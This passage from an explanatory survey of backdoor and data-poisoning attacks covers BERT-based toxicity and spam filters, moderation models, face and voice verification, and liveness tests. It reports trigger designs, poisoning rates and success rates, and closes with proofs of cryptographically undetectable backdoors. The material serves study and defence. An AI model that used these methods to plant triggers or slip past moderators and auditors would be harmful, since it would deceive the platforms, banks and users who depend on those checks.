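| Toxicity, other tweets | 100% | 80.9 |
| Spam, no attack | 0.4% | 99.0 |
| Spam, victim's data | 57.8% | 98.8 |
| Spam, other emails | 60.5% | 68.8 |

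The toxicity attack had a nearly perfect success rate, even when the attacker had never seen the victim's data. A separate team repeated the attack in *Detecting Backdoors in Deep Text Classifiers* and got 96.3% of triggered posts through.

Spam was much harder to get past the filter. A cruder method got 97.1% of the triggered spam through, but macro F1 on clean email fell to 41.0, so any buyer who tested the model would have rejected it. Kurita and colleagues suggest this is because spam contains so many signs that it is spam, such as repeated mentions of drugs and quick riches. In the toy model, an item with three times the usual evidence of harm scores 12 − 9 = 3 when it carries the trigger. The sigmoid converts that score to a 95.3% probability of harm, so the filter still catches it.

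These attacks were also easier to notice than one might expect from their success rates. Kurita and colleagues inserted three trigger words into each tweet and thirty into each email, or about one for every eleven ordinary words. Because the backdoors depend on rare words, they proposed detecting them by adding each word in the vocabulary to a sample of texts and recording how often the classifier changes its answer. Rare words that nearly always change it are suspicious. The trigger words stood out clearly in the toxicity model but less so in the spam model, where the backdoor was weaker.

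Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the model but controls up to 3% of its training data, for example by posting text on websites that developers copy. They fine-tuned BERT on 32,450 comments, half toxic and half not, taken from a set of 159,571 from a public competition on Kaggle, a data-science site.

When the trigger was lookalike characters, 87 poisoned comments (0.3% of the training data) were enough to give the attack a 97.91% success rate. The poisoned model still scored about 95% on clean comments, compared with 94.8% for an unpoisoned model, on a measure where guessing scores 50% and a perfect model scores 100%.

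For platforms that check spelling, Li and colleagues instead used sentences from a text generator as triggers. Each sentence was different, and the model learned to recognise the generator's style. With a simple generator and 1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time. With a better generator and 3% poisoned, it succeeded 97% of the time, even though the test sentences covered different topics from the training sentences.

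The 97% may overstate the backdoor's effect. Li and colleagues replaced the second half of each original comment with generated text, which may have removed some of the abuse, so a clean model might have passed some of the same comments. They also judged fluency with a language model, which doesn't show whether a moderator would find the comments strange.

In 2022, Cui and colleagues released OpenBackdoor, a toolkit that runs twelve text attacks and five defences under the same conditions. Its datasets include two of toxic posts, with 5,823 and 11,915 training examples. Earlier papers had reported attack success rates near 100% with little loss of accuracy on clean text. Cui and colleagues found that success depended heavily on the length of the test texts and on how much data the victim used for fine-tuning, and concluded that earlier work may have overestimated these attacks. The toxic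 posts averaged 14 words in one dataset and 24 in the other, so results on them may not apply to platforms that host long posts.

### The 2025 studies

*The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation* (Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that gets one specific misogynistic comment past moderation without adding a trigger phrase to it. The attacker finds "opponents", existing training examples that push the model away from the right answer on that comment, and adds copies or paraphrases of them to the training data. On two datasets, adding a small number of examples could be enough to change the decision, while performance on other comments barely changed. The attack also worked on models other than the one used to design it.

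This attack is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor in the strict sense, so the attacker has to choose the comment before the victim trains the model. That seriously limits someone who wants to harass a different person every day, but it matters less to a group that wants to spread one slogan or piece of propaganda many times. The usual defenses help less here because there is no trigger to find.

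In *FABLE*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attacked both the accuracy and the fairness of abuse detection. They imagine a social media company hiring a spy to sabotage a rival's moderation system from the inside. The spy adds triggers to harmless posts associated with a minority group and relabels those posts as abusive.

The researchers tested three types of model on 16,672 online comments, with race as the group attribute, and 6,883 tweets, with gender. Poisoning reduced the accuracy of a standard BERT model trained on the comments from 73.6% to 65.2%, but the gap between the groups in how often the model flagged posts rose only from 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points. In another model, the same gap rose from 1.1 to 10.3 points, the worst result of the three, even though it was designed to reduce bias. Platforms that use such a model shouldn't treat its bias protection as a defence against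 poisoning.

However, the unattacked BERT model was barely more accurate than a model that called every comment harmless. Such a model would be right about 72.6% of the time, because only 27.4% of the comments were toxic.

FABLE uses the method of a backdoor attack but isn't stealthy, because an ordinary test would reveal the drop of eight percentage points in clean accuracy. Liang and colleagues contrast their attack with ordinary backdoors and suggest that its triggers act partly as noise that skews predictions for a group. They report accuracy and fairness gaps but no attack success rate, so it isn't clear how reliably one of their triggers could get a chosen post removed.

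Kurita and colleagues' attack on toxicity detection and Li and colleagues' attack fit the strict definition, because one kind of trigger works on almost any toxic post and performance on clean data hardly changes. The spam attack that used substitute emails is a doubtful case, because its macro F1 on clean data was only 68.8, compared with 99.0 for the model without a backdoor, and that drop would have exposed the attack.

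### Getting harmless posts removed

An attacker can also reverse the target label, so that harmless posts with the trigger are taken down. In the toy example, the backdoored model would compute z = 4h + 9t, and a harmless post with the trigger would score 99.3%. An attacker could use this to silence a political movement, suppress complaints about a company or damage a rival platform's reputation.

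Someone who wants to get their own abuse published can add any trigger they like, but a censor doesn't write the posts they want blocked, so they need a trigger that the victims will use without knowing that it is one. It could be a campaign's slogan, a person's name or a logo that appears in supporters' photos. The censor could also spread a picture or piece of text that the victims are likely to share.

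Names can work as triggers. Kurita and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a film-review classifier label any negative text as positive if it mentioned one of five technology companies. The backdoor worked every time, and the model still classified 92% of clean reviews correctly. They didn't test whether names could make a moderation model remove posts, but training doesn't favour one label over the other, so there is little reason to expect a different result.

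A trigger that people use naturally is much easier to discover. If a slogan appears in one post in 500, a test set of 10,000 posts will contain about 20 posts with it, and a backdoored model will flag nearly all the harmless ones. Overall accuracy falls by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is easy to miss, but a tester who looks at results for that slogan will see the problem at once. Users also appeal when a platform deletes their harmless posts, though they rarely complain when it leaves their abusive ones up, and a cluster of appeals about one slogan is a good clue.

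It's harder to establish that somebody planted the behaviour. Liang and colleagues cite earlier research in which abuse detectors were more likely to flag tweets in African-American English, with no attacker involved. In *Detecting Backdoors in Deep Text Classifiers*, a backdoor detector wrongly flagged clean models trained on offensive tweets because adding two offensive words to a harmless tweet made the models call it offensive almost every time, which is reasonable for such a model. A platform should correct a classifier that deletes innocent posts about one group, whatever the cause.

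### From the laboratory to a platform

In the experiments above, a post usually goes straight into a single model, and the model's score decides the result. A large platform may alter the post before any model processes it, replace the model every few weeks, and consult other evidence before deciding. Researchers have measured how some of these steps affect backdoors, but the effects of the others have to be inferred from how the triggers work.

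**Text clean-up.** Many services convert unusual characters to standard ones, which would remove the lookalike letters that Li and colleagues used as triggers. They acknowledge that a word-error checker could also filter these out. Such a filter can delete legitimate symbols from mathematical formulas, and it would not catch a trigger that is a fluent sentence or a writing style, because every word is spelled correctly.

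The generated-sentence trigger may also be less useful to an attacker now than in 2021, when machine-written text was still unusual in comment sections. On a platform where many users write with AI tools, innocent posts might set off a trigger based on a generator's style, making the model's errors easier to notice. This is an inference, and a newer generator with a distinctive style might not have this problem.

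Platforms shrink and recompress most uploads, which discards fine detail. This is likely to damage a faint trigger pattern more than a large patch, and a trigger that is an object in the scene should survive almost any processing that leaves the picture recognisable. But recompression isn't a dependable defence, because if the attacker's training images went through the same process, the model would have learned from whatever was left of the pattern.

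Researchers have run many backdoor experiments on images in general. *BackdoorBench* (2024) compares 20 attacks with 32 defences in 11,492 pairings, and lists new application scenarios as one direction for future work. Large benchmarks like this show which attacks and defences work under standard conditions, but a platform would have to measure for itself how well a trigger works after the platform's own resizing and compression.

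Kurita and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives when the victim fine-tunes the model with larger adjustments at each step and smaller batches of examples. In toxicity detection, the share of triggered posts that got through fell from 96.7% to 81.7% in one setting and from 100% to 91.3% in another. It stayed at 100% when the attacker had the victim's data. A model without the backdoor, trained the same way, missed 13.9% of the same posts, so the backdoor remained mostly effective in every case.

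Frequent retraining might weaken the backdoor further, but only if each new model starts from the previous one. A platform that retrains from the same downloaded weights every month restores the full backdoor each time.

Retraining can't remove a backdoor that comes from poisoned data if the poisoned examples are still in the dataset, because the new model will learn the trigger again. A platform that trains only on the last 90 days of posts would drop the poisoned examples after 90 days, and the attacker would have to supply more. But retraining on recent posts also gives outsiders regular opportunities to do so, as Huang and colleagues' simulation of guard-model retraining showed.

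A platform may combine its classifier with a second model, user reports, the account's history and a database of known illegal images. A trigger that fools the classifier has no direct effect on these other signals. Suppose the trigger gets 97% of harmful posts past the classifier, and an independent second model misses 10% of harmful posts. If the platform removes a post when either model flags it, only 9.7% get through.

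The result depends on how the platform combines the two models' scores. In the toy example, the triggered post has z = −5 in the backdoored model and z = 4 in a clean one. If the platform adds the two, the total is −1, which the sigmoid turns into 27%, and the post stays up. Removing posts that either model flags avoids this, but it removes every harmless post that either model wrongly flags, so a platform might prefer to combine the scores.

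The 9.7% figure also holds only if the two models fail independently. Classifiers often start from the same public model or learn from the same labelled posts, in which case the trigger may well fool both.

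## How do backdoors let an impostor past face and voice checks?

A face or voice check runs several models in sequence, and a backdoor in one of them helps an impostor only if the whole check still ends in a match. The most useful places for a backdoor are the network that produces the embeddings and the step that compares them. Researchers have planted backdoors there that let one person pass as nearly anyone enrolled, but they usually controlled the training or a large part of the training data.

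### The stages of a face check

When a bank customer holds up a phone to log in, a detection model first finds the face in the picture. An alignment step then locates points such as the eyes and mouth, and rotates and crops the picture so that every face has the same size and position. The liveness test (presentation attack detection) checks for photos, screens and masks.

Next, the embedding network turns the cropped face into an embedding. For example, the public model that Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir attacked in *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) reduces 76,800 numbers (160 by 160 pixels in three colours) to 512. The last stage compares the new embedding with the customer's stored one.

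| Stage with the backdoor | What the attacker could gain | What could still stop an impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The camera overlooks a face, or treats something else in the picture as the face | Without a face there is no login, and the later stages still examine a wrongly chosen one |
| Alignment | A badly cropped face with an unreliable embedding | The comparison will usually reject it |
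| Liveness test | A photo, screen or mask passes as a live person | The comparison rejects it unless it looks like the customer |
| Embedding | The impostor's embedding is close to the customer's | The liveness test, if the impostor uses a fake; a person who looks at both pictures |
| Comparison | Two embeddings count as a match although they aren't similar | The liveness test, as above; a second, independent comparison |

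The entries for detection and alignment are inferences from what those stages do. Backdoors in these stages mostly make the check fail, which keeps the impostor out. They would be more useful to someone trying to avoid detection by a surveillance camera.

If the backdoor is in the comparison step, an impostor who shows their own face passes the earlier stages because the face is real and live. Only the match is wrong, and the earlier stages don't check it.

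Voice checks work similarly. The software isolates the speech, may test whether it comes from a loudspeaker, then computes an embedding and compares it with the stored one.

### Why verification is harder to backdoor than identification

An identification model matches each sample to one person on a fixed list. Someone who poisons its training data can choose a name on that list and train the model to give that name whenever the trigger is present. A verification model instead learns to produce embeddings that are close together for samples of one person and far apart for samples of different people, and the operator then uses it on customers who may enrol years later. The attacker can't label a poisoned example with the name of someone who isn't in the training data, so the trigger has to move the attacker's embedding close to one that may not exist when the model is trained.

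Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, tried the same backdoor on both tasks. As triggers, they used clicks, like those of a pen or a computer mouse, digitally mixed into speech at about the same volume as the speech. The training data came from 5,994 speakers. With one click and one target speaker, the identification model identified 97.49% of the triggered recordings as the target, although only 0.85% of the training data was poisoned. Its accuracy on clean recordings was 92.14%, compared with 92.17% for an unpoisoned model.

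The researchers then planted up to 50 clicks in one model, each for a different target. The headline success rate of 95.04% is for the best of the 50 targets. The average over all 50 was between 60% and 69%, depending on the volume of the clicks, and the lowest rate for any target in those runs was 46%.

Using the same click for 20 targets didn't work. The model output the intended target 5.08% of the time and one of the other 19 targets 94.71% of the time. The click therefore activated the backdoor almost every time, but produced the intended target only about as often as chance would (one in 20, or 5%).

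To test verification, Fortier and colleagues reused the model with 20 clicks and 20 targets. They paired each target with the most similar voice among 1,211 people who weren't in the training data, and checked whether the click let an impostor pass as that person. For most pairs, the click worked less than 20% of the time.

Another test deliberately favoured the attack by using the 20 most similar pairs of speakers that could be found, with similarities from 0.75 to 0.98. Several pairs with a similarity above 0.80 had success rates over 90%, but some other attacks failed despite high similarity. Few people have such a close match in the training data. For most of the 1,211 people, the closest training speaker had a similarity between 0.50 and 0.70. A backdoor tied to one training speaker therefore mainly threatens people who already sound like that speaker.

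### Universal impersonation with a face

An attacker who doesn't know in advance which customer they will impersonate can make the system accept one face as a match for everybody. In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) trained a system to output "match" whenever one of the two faces it compared was the attacker's. The attacker's face is the trigger, and the attacker can use it to impersonate even customers who enrol after the training.

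Three researchers assumed an attacker who runs the whole training process, such as a company that sells ready-trained models. The training set had 2.9 million photos of 8,077 people, none of whom appeared in the test data. Each researcher took a turn as the attacker. They used ten photos of the attacker for training and three new ones for testing, taken with different cameras, in different lighting and from different angles. The attacker then tried to pass as each of 5,749 enrolled people.

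The table shows the range across the three attackers and, for single tries, across their photos. In poisoned pairs, the researchers inserted the attacker's face and labelled the pair a match.

| Share of training pairs poisoned | Success with one try | Success within three tries | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6–1.8% | 1.5–2.7% | 94.5% |
| 1% | 56–79% | 84–86% | 93.5–94.3% |
| 2% | 82–97% | 95–99% | 93.1–94.3% |
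| 3% | 85–98% | about 99% | 93.2–94.4% |

The weakest result, 3%, came from a photo showing the attacker from the side, while most of the training photos were frontal. The backdoor also worked on frames from YouTube videos, where one attacker could pass as 99.46% of 1,595 people within three tries. Clean accuracy on the YouTube frames was 85.7% with the backdoor and 85.9% without it.

The first row of the table shows that even without a backdoor, the system accepted these three strangers in at least 0.55% of single tries, which is at least 55 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 in NIST's revised guidelines. A bank would set a much stricter threshold. Guo, Tondi and Barni used the same threshold throughout, so their results don't show how many of the false matches would remain under a stricter one. The system was also weak by current standards, since Zehavi and colleagues put the accuracy of leading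 face recognition systems at over 99%.

The researchers put the backdoor in the step that compares embeddings. Many systems do this with a fixed formula such as the cosine, but this one used a small trained network that takes the differences between two embeddings and returns the probability of a match. They trained only this network and left the embedding network unchanged, so the attacker's embedding stayed the same, but the comparison network learned to accept it. A system that uses the cosine has no trained comparison to backdoor, so the attacker would have to tamper with the embedding network instead.

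### Universal impersonation with a voice

That is a harder task, because a single embedding then has to be close to everybody's. Suppose that n customers have embeddings of length 1, with an average similarity of r between different customers. The sum of these embeddings has length √(n + n(n − 1)r), and an impostor's total similarity to all the customers can't exceed that length. Dividing by n gives the highest possible average similarity:

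√((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

If 100 customers have unrelated voices (an average similarity r of 0), the limit is 0.1, which is too low to help an impostor. With many customers the limit approaches √r, so to reach the threshold T for all of them, an impostor needs r to be at least about T². For a threshold of 0.75, that is an average similarity of 0.56 between customers. Two typical strangers' voices would still score below the threshold, but with less room for error than in a system that spreads voices far apart. A higher threshold makes this kind of backdoor harder to plant.

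Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Verification*, found that giving every training speaker the same trigger either failed or made the model much worse at telling people apart. So they sorted the speakers into 20 groups of similar voices and used a different quiet tone as the trigger for each group. The attacker doesn't know which group a customer belongs to, so they play all 20 tones in turn and succeed if any of them passes. Zhai and colleagues could alter any of the training data, and poisoned 15% of it, but had no control over the training itself.

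*A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who also controls the training. The attacker uses their voice as the trigger, as in the master-key attack on faces, and changes the training so that the model learns to treat this voice as similar to everyone else's.

The table shows results for the same type of network on two public datasets. TIMIT contains clean studio recordings, and VoxCeleb contains noisy speech from YouTube. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts strangers as often as it rejects the right person, so lower is better.

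| Attack | Success, TIMIT | Equal error rate, TIMIT | Success, VoxCeleb | Equal error rate, VoxCeleb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 2.5% | 4.3% | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| One trigger for everyone | 0.0% | 7.7% | 99.5% | 21.1% |
| Zhai and colleagues, 20 triggers | 63.5% | 5.3% | 52.0% | 13.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues, attacker's voice | 92.0% | 4.5% | 87.4% | 14.4% |

The 99.5% success rate on VoxCeleb is consistent with the geometry above. One trigger could match everyone only after the model had become very bad at telling voices apart. Its equal error rate was 21.1%, which an owner would notice.

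Zhai and colleagues' success rates assume that the service allows 20 tries. If exactly one tone worked for each vulnerable customer and the service locked the account after three failures, an attacker who picked tones at random would succeed about 9.5% of the time on TIMIT instead of 63.5%. Fortier and colleagues also reported that the attack's grouping method was unsuccessful on large collections such as their set of 5,994 speakers.

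Zhao and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if any of several tries passed. They tested with the same ten recordings of the attacker they had used in training, so the success rates don't show how well newly spoken sentences would work. The master-key study on faces is stronger evidence on this point because its test photos were new.

In *MASTERKEY*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) aimed to design an attack that needs neither control of the training nor many attempts. The attacker publishes a poisoned dataset or model and waits for a voice-login provider to use it. The trigger is about three seconds of synthetic speech in a voice close to the average of many speakers. They poisoned 53 models built on six types of network and tried to impersonate 310 people whose voices were not in the models' training data.

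The main test used a poisoning rate of 15%. The table gives two results for each poisoned network because the researchers trained each one with two loss functions.

| Network | Trigger accepted before poisoning | Trigger accepted after poisoning | Equal error rate before | Equal error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Vector | 0% | 100% / 100% | 4.8% | 5.7% / 10.6% |
| VGG-M | 52.2% | 87.5% / 100% | 9.4% | 8.5% / 11.2% |
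| ResNet-50 | 4.7% | 78.3% / 75.5% | 6.4% | 8.7% / 9.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 0% | 72.4% / 74.1% | 7.8% | 6.8% / 9.1% |
| AERT | 0% | 77.8% / 72.1% | 11.3% | 7.5% / 16.6% |
| ECAPA | 64.1% | 79.6% / 70.7% | 5.6% | 9.6% / 12.4% |

Two of the networks accepted the trigger more than half the time before any poisoning. An average voice is already fairly close to many real ones, so part of the attack's success comes from a weakness of ordinary voice models rather than a backdoor. For ECAPA, poisoning raised the trigger's acceptance rate by only 7 to 16 percentage points and roughly doubled the equal error rate. The D-Vector result is much clearer evidence of a backdoor, because poisoning with one loss function raised acceptance from 0% to 100% with little damage to normal use.

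The poisoning rate also mattered, but its effect varied by network. The attack's success rate on D-Vector fell to 0% when the poisoning rate dropped below 9%. On ResNet-50 and AERT, it was still about 40% when 1% of the audio was poisoned. On VGG-M, it ranged from 43% to 87.5%, so at its lowest the attack worked no better than playing the trigger to a clean model.

The main test poisoned recordings from every speaker in the dataset. A dishonest data supplier could do this more easily than an outsider who can add only a few files. D-Vector stopped accepting the trigger when fewer than 75% of the speakers had poisoned recordings. Poisoning a dataset of 500 speakers made all 921 people in another dataset vulnerable, while poisoning one of 200 speakers made only 245 of them vulnerable.

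Guo, Chen and colleagues reasoned that a large enough dataset contains somebody similar to almost any future customer. They found that the average similarity between a new speaker and the closest training speaker rose from about 0.5 with 100 training speakers to over 0.7 with 900. But Fortier and colleagues, who used a different model, found that most people's closest match among nearly 6,000 speakers still had a similarity of only 0.50 to 0.70. New customers' exposure seems to depend on the network as well as the amount of data.

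The researchers also tested the trigger outside the computer by playing it through a loudspeaker to an iPhone 20 centimetres to a metre away. Most of the success rates on four poisoned models stayed above 80%. For the telephone test, they played the trigger into one phone during a call and ran their models on the audio from the other end. Phone lines remove high and low frequencies, and the attack worked noticeably less well unless the poisoned training audio imitated this distortion. When it did, the paper gives the success rate as 80% for all six networks in one passage and as an average of over 60% in another.

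These tests show that the trigger can survive a loudspeaker and a phone line, but they didn't involve a bank's live voice login. A careful buyer could detect the poisoned audio because it all sounds like the average speaker. A simple search for recordings close to that average found all 50 poisoned recordings in a set of 2,550 without discarding any clean ones.

### Errors that affect only chosen people

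Zehavi and colleagues planted backdoors that cause mistakes only about people the attacker chose in advance. Any ordinary photo of these people acts as the trigger, so they don't have to wear anything special or change their appearance. The attacker needs access to the model's weights and some photos of the chosen people, but doesn't need training data or have to retrain the model.

One type of backdoor stops the system from recognising a chosen person. When the researchers tested it on ten celebrities, one at a time, the system judged two photos of the same celebrity to be different people between 97.02% and 98.31% of the time. This would help someone on a watchlist get past an airport camera, and could lock a chosen customer out of their own account. It would not help an impostor, who needs the system to mistake them for someone else.

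The other type of backdoor merges two people, so that the system treats them as the same person. After the researchers merged Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, the system accepted a photo of one as a match for the other 98.47% of the time. In the test most comparable with an earlier attack on model weights, the average success rate was 94.82%, while the earlier attack's was about 37%. Someone who had been merged with another person could use that person's passport at an automated gate, though a border officer who looked at the photo would probably notice.

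In most of the experiments, clean accuracy for everyone else fell by less than 0.05%. Several attackers could tamper with the same model without knowing about each other. Putting backdoors for all ten celebrities in one model reduced the success rate for each by no more than 1.01%.

The edit changes only the model's last layer, which many developers retrain to adapt a public model to their own task. An attacker could therefore upload the edited model to a hub and describe it as an improved version of the original. Detectors that search for an added pattern can't find this backdoor because it doesn't use one.

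Merging two people is less powerful than universal impersonation because the attacker has to choose the victim before the service deploys the model. It suits an attacker who plans to use one particular passport, but not one who wants to defraud thousands of bank customers. But it works on systems that compare embeddings with a fixed formula, and the master-key attack on faces was not tried on those systems.

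### Triggers that work in front of a camera

A trigger that several people can share has to be something they can wear, do or bring with them, and it must still work when distance, angle and lighting change. *FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) describes an early example, a 2017 attack by Chen and colleagues in which the trigger was a pair of black-rimmed glasses. Glasses look ordinary and anyone can put them on, but border staff often ask travellers to take them off. Makeup is harder to remove on the spot. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) gives the example of subtle makeup that makes a model mistake one man for another.

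Sarkar and colleagues looked for triggers that a border officer couldn't confiscate. They started with FaceApp photo filters that make a face look older or younger, or add makeup or a smile. Their model identified ten celebrities, and the filter was meant to make it mistake one particular celebrity for another. With 15% of the training data poisoned, this worked between 68% and 95% of the time, and accuracy on clean images stayed above 90%. Such a filter could fool a dating site that checks uploaded profile pictures, but a person standing in front of a camera can't apply one to their face.

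They then used real facial expressions as triggers in a second model, which also recognized ten people. The model was meant to identify anyone who smiled, raised their eyebrows, narrowed their eyes or slightly opened their mouth as one chosen person. The success rates ranged from 30% to 90%, but the researchers had to set the poisoning rate at 33% or 50% because the dataset had so few photos of each person. They also had only ten triggered test photos for each expression. The best result, for smiling, was nine out of ten, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 56% to nearly 100%.

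Another drawback of using a smile as a trigger is that ordinary people smile at cameras all the time, and this model would often give them the wrong name. Sarkar and colleagues trained on expressionless faces for the normal task, but a buyer's test photos would probably include plenty of smiles, and the errors would be obvious. An unusual expression would be safer for the attacker. Both experiments also only tested identification from a fixed list of people, so they don't show that an expression could unlock the account of someone who enrols later.

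The trigger can also be in the room instead of on the person. In *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) used LED lamps that flicker too fast for people to notice. Many digital cameras record a picture line by line, so the flicker appears as coloured stripes. The attacker installs the lamps where the victim will enrol, and the system stores the victim's face with the stripes. Later, the attacker stands under similar lamps and tries to pass as the victim. Attackers succeeded within three tries up to 88% of the time in simulation and up to 40% of the time with real lamps and phones.

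The attacker needs only some control over the lighting at enrolment and login, not access to the model or its training data. If the service retrains its model on the enrolment photos, the stripes can become a true backdoor. If it only stores an embedding of the striped photo, the model hasn't changed, so the attack isn't a backdoor by the definition in the first section. A service could make the attack harder by asking customers to enrol in more than one place, because the stripes would then be missing from some of the photos.

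### Getting a fake face past the liveness test

In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) planted a backdoor in the liveness test. Their trigger was one fake, a face displayed on a screen. They replaced some of the live faces in the training data with versions that looked almost the same but carried hidden features of the fake. They wanted the model to accept this fake as a live person while still rejecting other fakes.

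They attacked two liveness models on two public video datasets. On the first dataset, the backdoor got the chosen fake past both models 100% of the time, but only at poisoning rates of 50% and 60%. On the second, the best result the paper lists was 43%, at a poisoning rate of 80%. These poisoning rates are far higher than the 1% to 3% in the master-key attack on faces. A supplier of the whole dataset could poison that much of it, but a labeller or an ordinary user almost certainly couldn't.

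Iwamatsu and colleagues describe the loss of normal accuracy as very small, but their numbers only partly support this. They measured accuracy by averaging the rate at which the model accepts fakes (for the type of fake it handles worst) with the rate at which it rejects live people. In one of the two 100% cases, this average error rose from 12.68% to 19.06%, which an owner could easily notice. In the other, it fell from 2.56% to 1.98%.

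The researchers tested the liveness model without a face comparison behind it. To rob a particular customer, an attacker would need a fake that both triggers the backdoor and looks like that customer, so they would have to know who the victim is before the model is trained. A fake showing a master face would avoid this, because the comparison would accept it as a match for anyone. This would require backdoors in both models, which might come from the same vendor. Accomplices could then use the master face without its owner being present. Guo, Tondi and Barni left this combination for future research.

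### From one model to a complete check

The success rate of a backdoor in one stage is only part of the chance that an impostor gets in:

P(login) = P(face found) × P(judged live, if found) × P(match, if judged live)

Suppose, for illustration, that a system finds every face, that its liveness test accepts 95% of live people and 2% of photos, and that a master face matches 96% of customers. The person with the master face gets in 91% of the time. An accomplice who holds up a photo of it gets in 1.9% of the time, even though the backdoor in the face comparison works equally well for both. The master-key attack on faces should therefore work almost as well in a complete system if the attacker appears in person, but should rarely work if the attacker relies on a photo and the liveness test is good.

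A trigger can also disrupt the other stages. Striped light might interfere with the liveness test, and large glasses might disrupt the face alignment. Multiplying success rates from separate experiments ignores these effects, so it gives only a rough estimate of the success rate against the complete system.

The experiments above show that an attack's success can depend heavily on the setting. The light attack's success rate fell from 88% to 40% when the researchers moved from simulation to real lamps. The click attack's success rate averaged 75% across 20 targets in identification but was mostly below 20% in verification. The MASTERKEY trigger depended on training audio that imitated a phone line. To know its own risk, a service would need to test its whole system, including its camera or phone line, its threshold and its limit on failed attempts.

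*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) argues that attacks on the training data are "far from feasible" because attackers often know nothing about the system they want to enter. This objection is convincing for a stranger trying to get into a bank's accounts, but much less so for an employee of the bank's vendor or for the publisher of a face model.

If a voice attacker's trigger is a recording, as in MASTERKEY, a detector that recognises sound from a loudspeaker could also expose the attack. Researchers have built such detectors, some of which use special hardware such as an array of microphones. A phone or smart speaker could use one, but a bank that receives a call has only the narrow band of sound that the phone line transmits. The bank can still require a second factor in addition to the voice match.

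## Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone who trains a classifier can hide a backdoor in it that no practical test will find, as long as some standard assumptions in cryptography hold. Most of the attacks described so far are much easier to detect. Kurita and colleagues found that the trigger words in their toxicity model stood out when they tried every word in the vocabulary, and the poisoned MASTERKEY recordings all sounded like the same average speaker. The proofs cover only particular kinds of model and tester, so they don't establish how many real services could face a backdoor like this.

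### What the proofs mean by "undetectable"

Suppose that someone tosses a coin and gives a tester either the clean model f or the backdoored model g. The tester runs a test A, which outputs 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "clean". The test's advantage is

|Pr[A(g) = 1] − Pr[A(f) = 1]|

A test's advantage is the difference between the rates at which it flags backdoored and clean models. For example, a test that flags 60% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.5. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has an advantage very close to zero.

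Here, a test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number the attacker chooses, such as the length of a secret key. The advantage of any such test has to shrink faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. The theorems therefore describe what happens as keys get longer and don't give a figure for a particular model. An attacker would have to pick a key long enough to make detection impractical on real computers, as designers of encryption systems do to prevent code-breaking.

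The definition also depends on whether the tester has black-box or white-box access. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) specifies that a white-box tester gets the training data as well as the weights. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, because someone who has the weights can also run all the black-box tests. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a much weaker version, for a tester who sees only average results such as overall accuracy. Many buyers are in that position and would miss even the toy backdoor in the first section.

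In every version, the backdoored model is compared with models from a specific honest training procedure. If a supplier promises an ordinary network and delivers something with an odd structure, the buyer can notice the difference, so the backdoor isn't white-box undetectable relative to the procedure the buyer asked for.

### A trigger that only the key holder can make

The black-box result uses digital signatures, which phones use to check that a software update comes from the phone's maker. The maker generates two linked keys, keeping the signing key secret and publishing the verification key. With the signing key, it can compute a signature for any message. The signature is a string of bits that depends on the whole message. Anyone with the verification key can check whether a signature is valid for a message, but can't feasibly produce a valid one without the signing key, even after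 seeing valid signatures on many other messages, including ones they chose.

Secure signatures exist if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate, because no one knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but nearly all of modern cryptography depends on them.

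Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simpler backdoor, which uses a secret code instead of a signature. The model computes n bits from the input and gives the attacker's chosen answer if all n match the code. An input chosen without knowledge of the code matches with probability 2^(−n). If n is 128, a tester who makes a billion queries a second for a year has less than one chance in 10^21 of finding a match. But anyone who can inspect the model's internals can read the code, and someone who collects enough triggered inputs can work it out.

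Replacing the code with a signature solves the second problem. Treat each input as a message m, which is most of the content, and a small remaining part s, which could be the least significant bits of some pixels. The backdoored model is then

- g(m, s) = the attacker's answer, if s is a valid signature of m
- g(m, s) = f(m, s), otherwise

The model contains only the verification key, and the attacker keeps the signing key. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs m and puts the signature in s. The original model can be of any type, and the attacker doesn't need its training data.

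Testing can't find this backdoor, because g and f differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. If a tester could efficiently find an input on which the two models disagree, the tester could forge a signature without the signing key, which the assumption about signatures rules out. This applies however the tester chooses inputs, including by random sampling, stress testing, or searching for adversarial examples.

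The same assumption prevents anyone but the attacker from creating new triggered posts. A user who sees a triggered post has seen one signed message, which doesn't help them sign another. They can repost an exact copy, but changing a word invalidates the signature. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. It would suit someone who sells access to a backdoor, because customers couldn't pass that access on.

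However, the backdoor isn't proven to be undetectable to someone who reads the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the part of the network that checks signatures, and an auditor might well notice it. The auditor still couldn't construct a triggered input to show what that part does, but could refuse the model. They also sketched a version that needs only about four layers and should look more like an ordinary trained network, but they didn't prove that it would escape detection.

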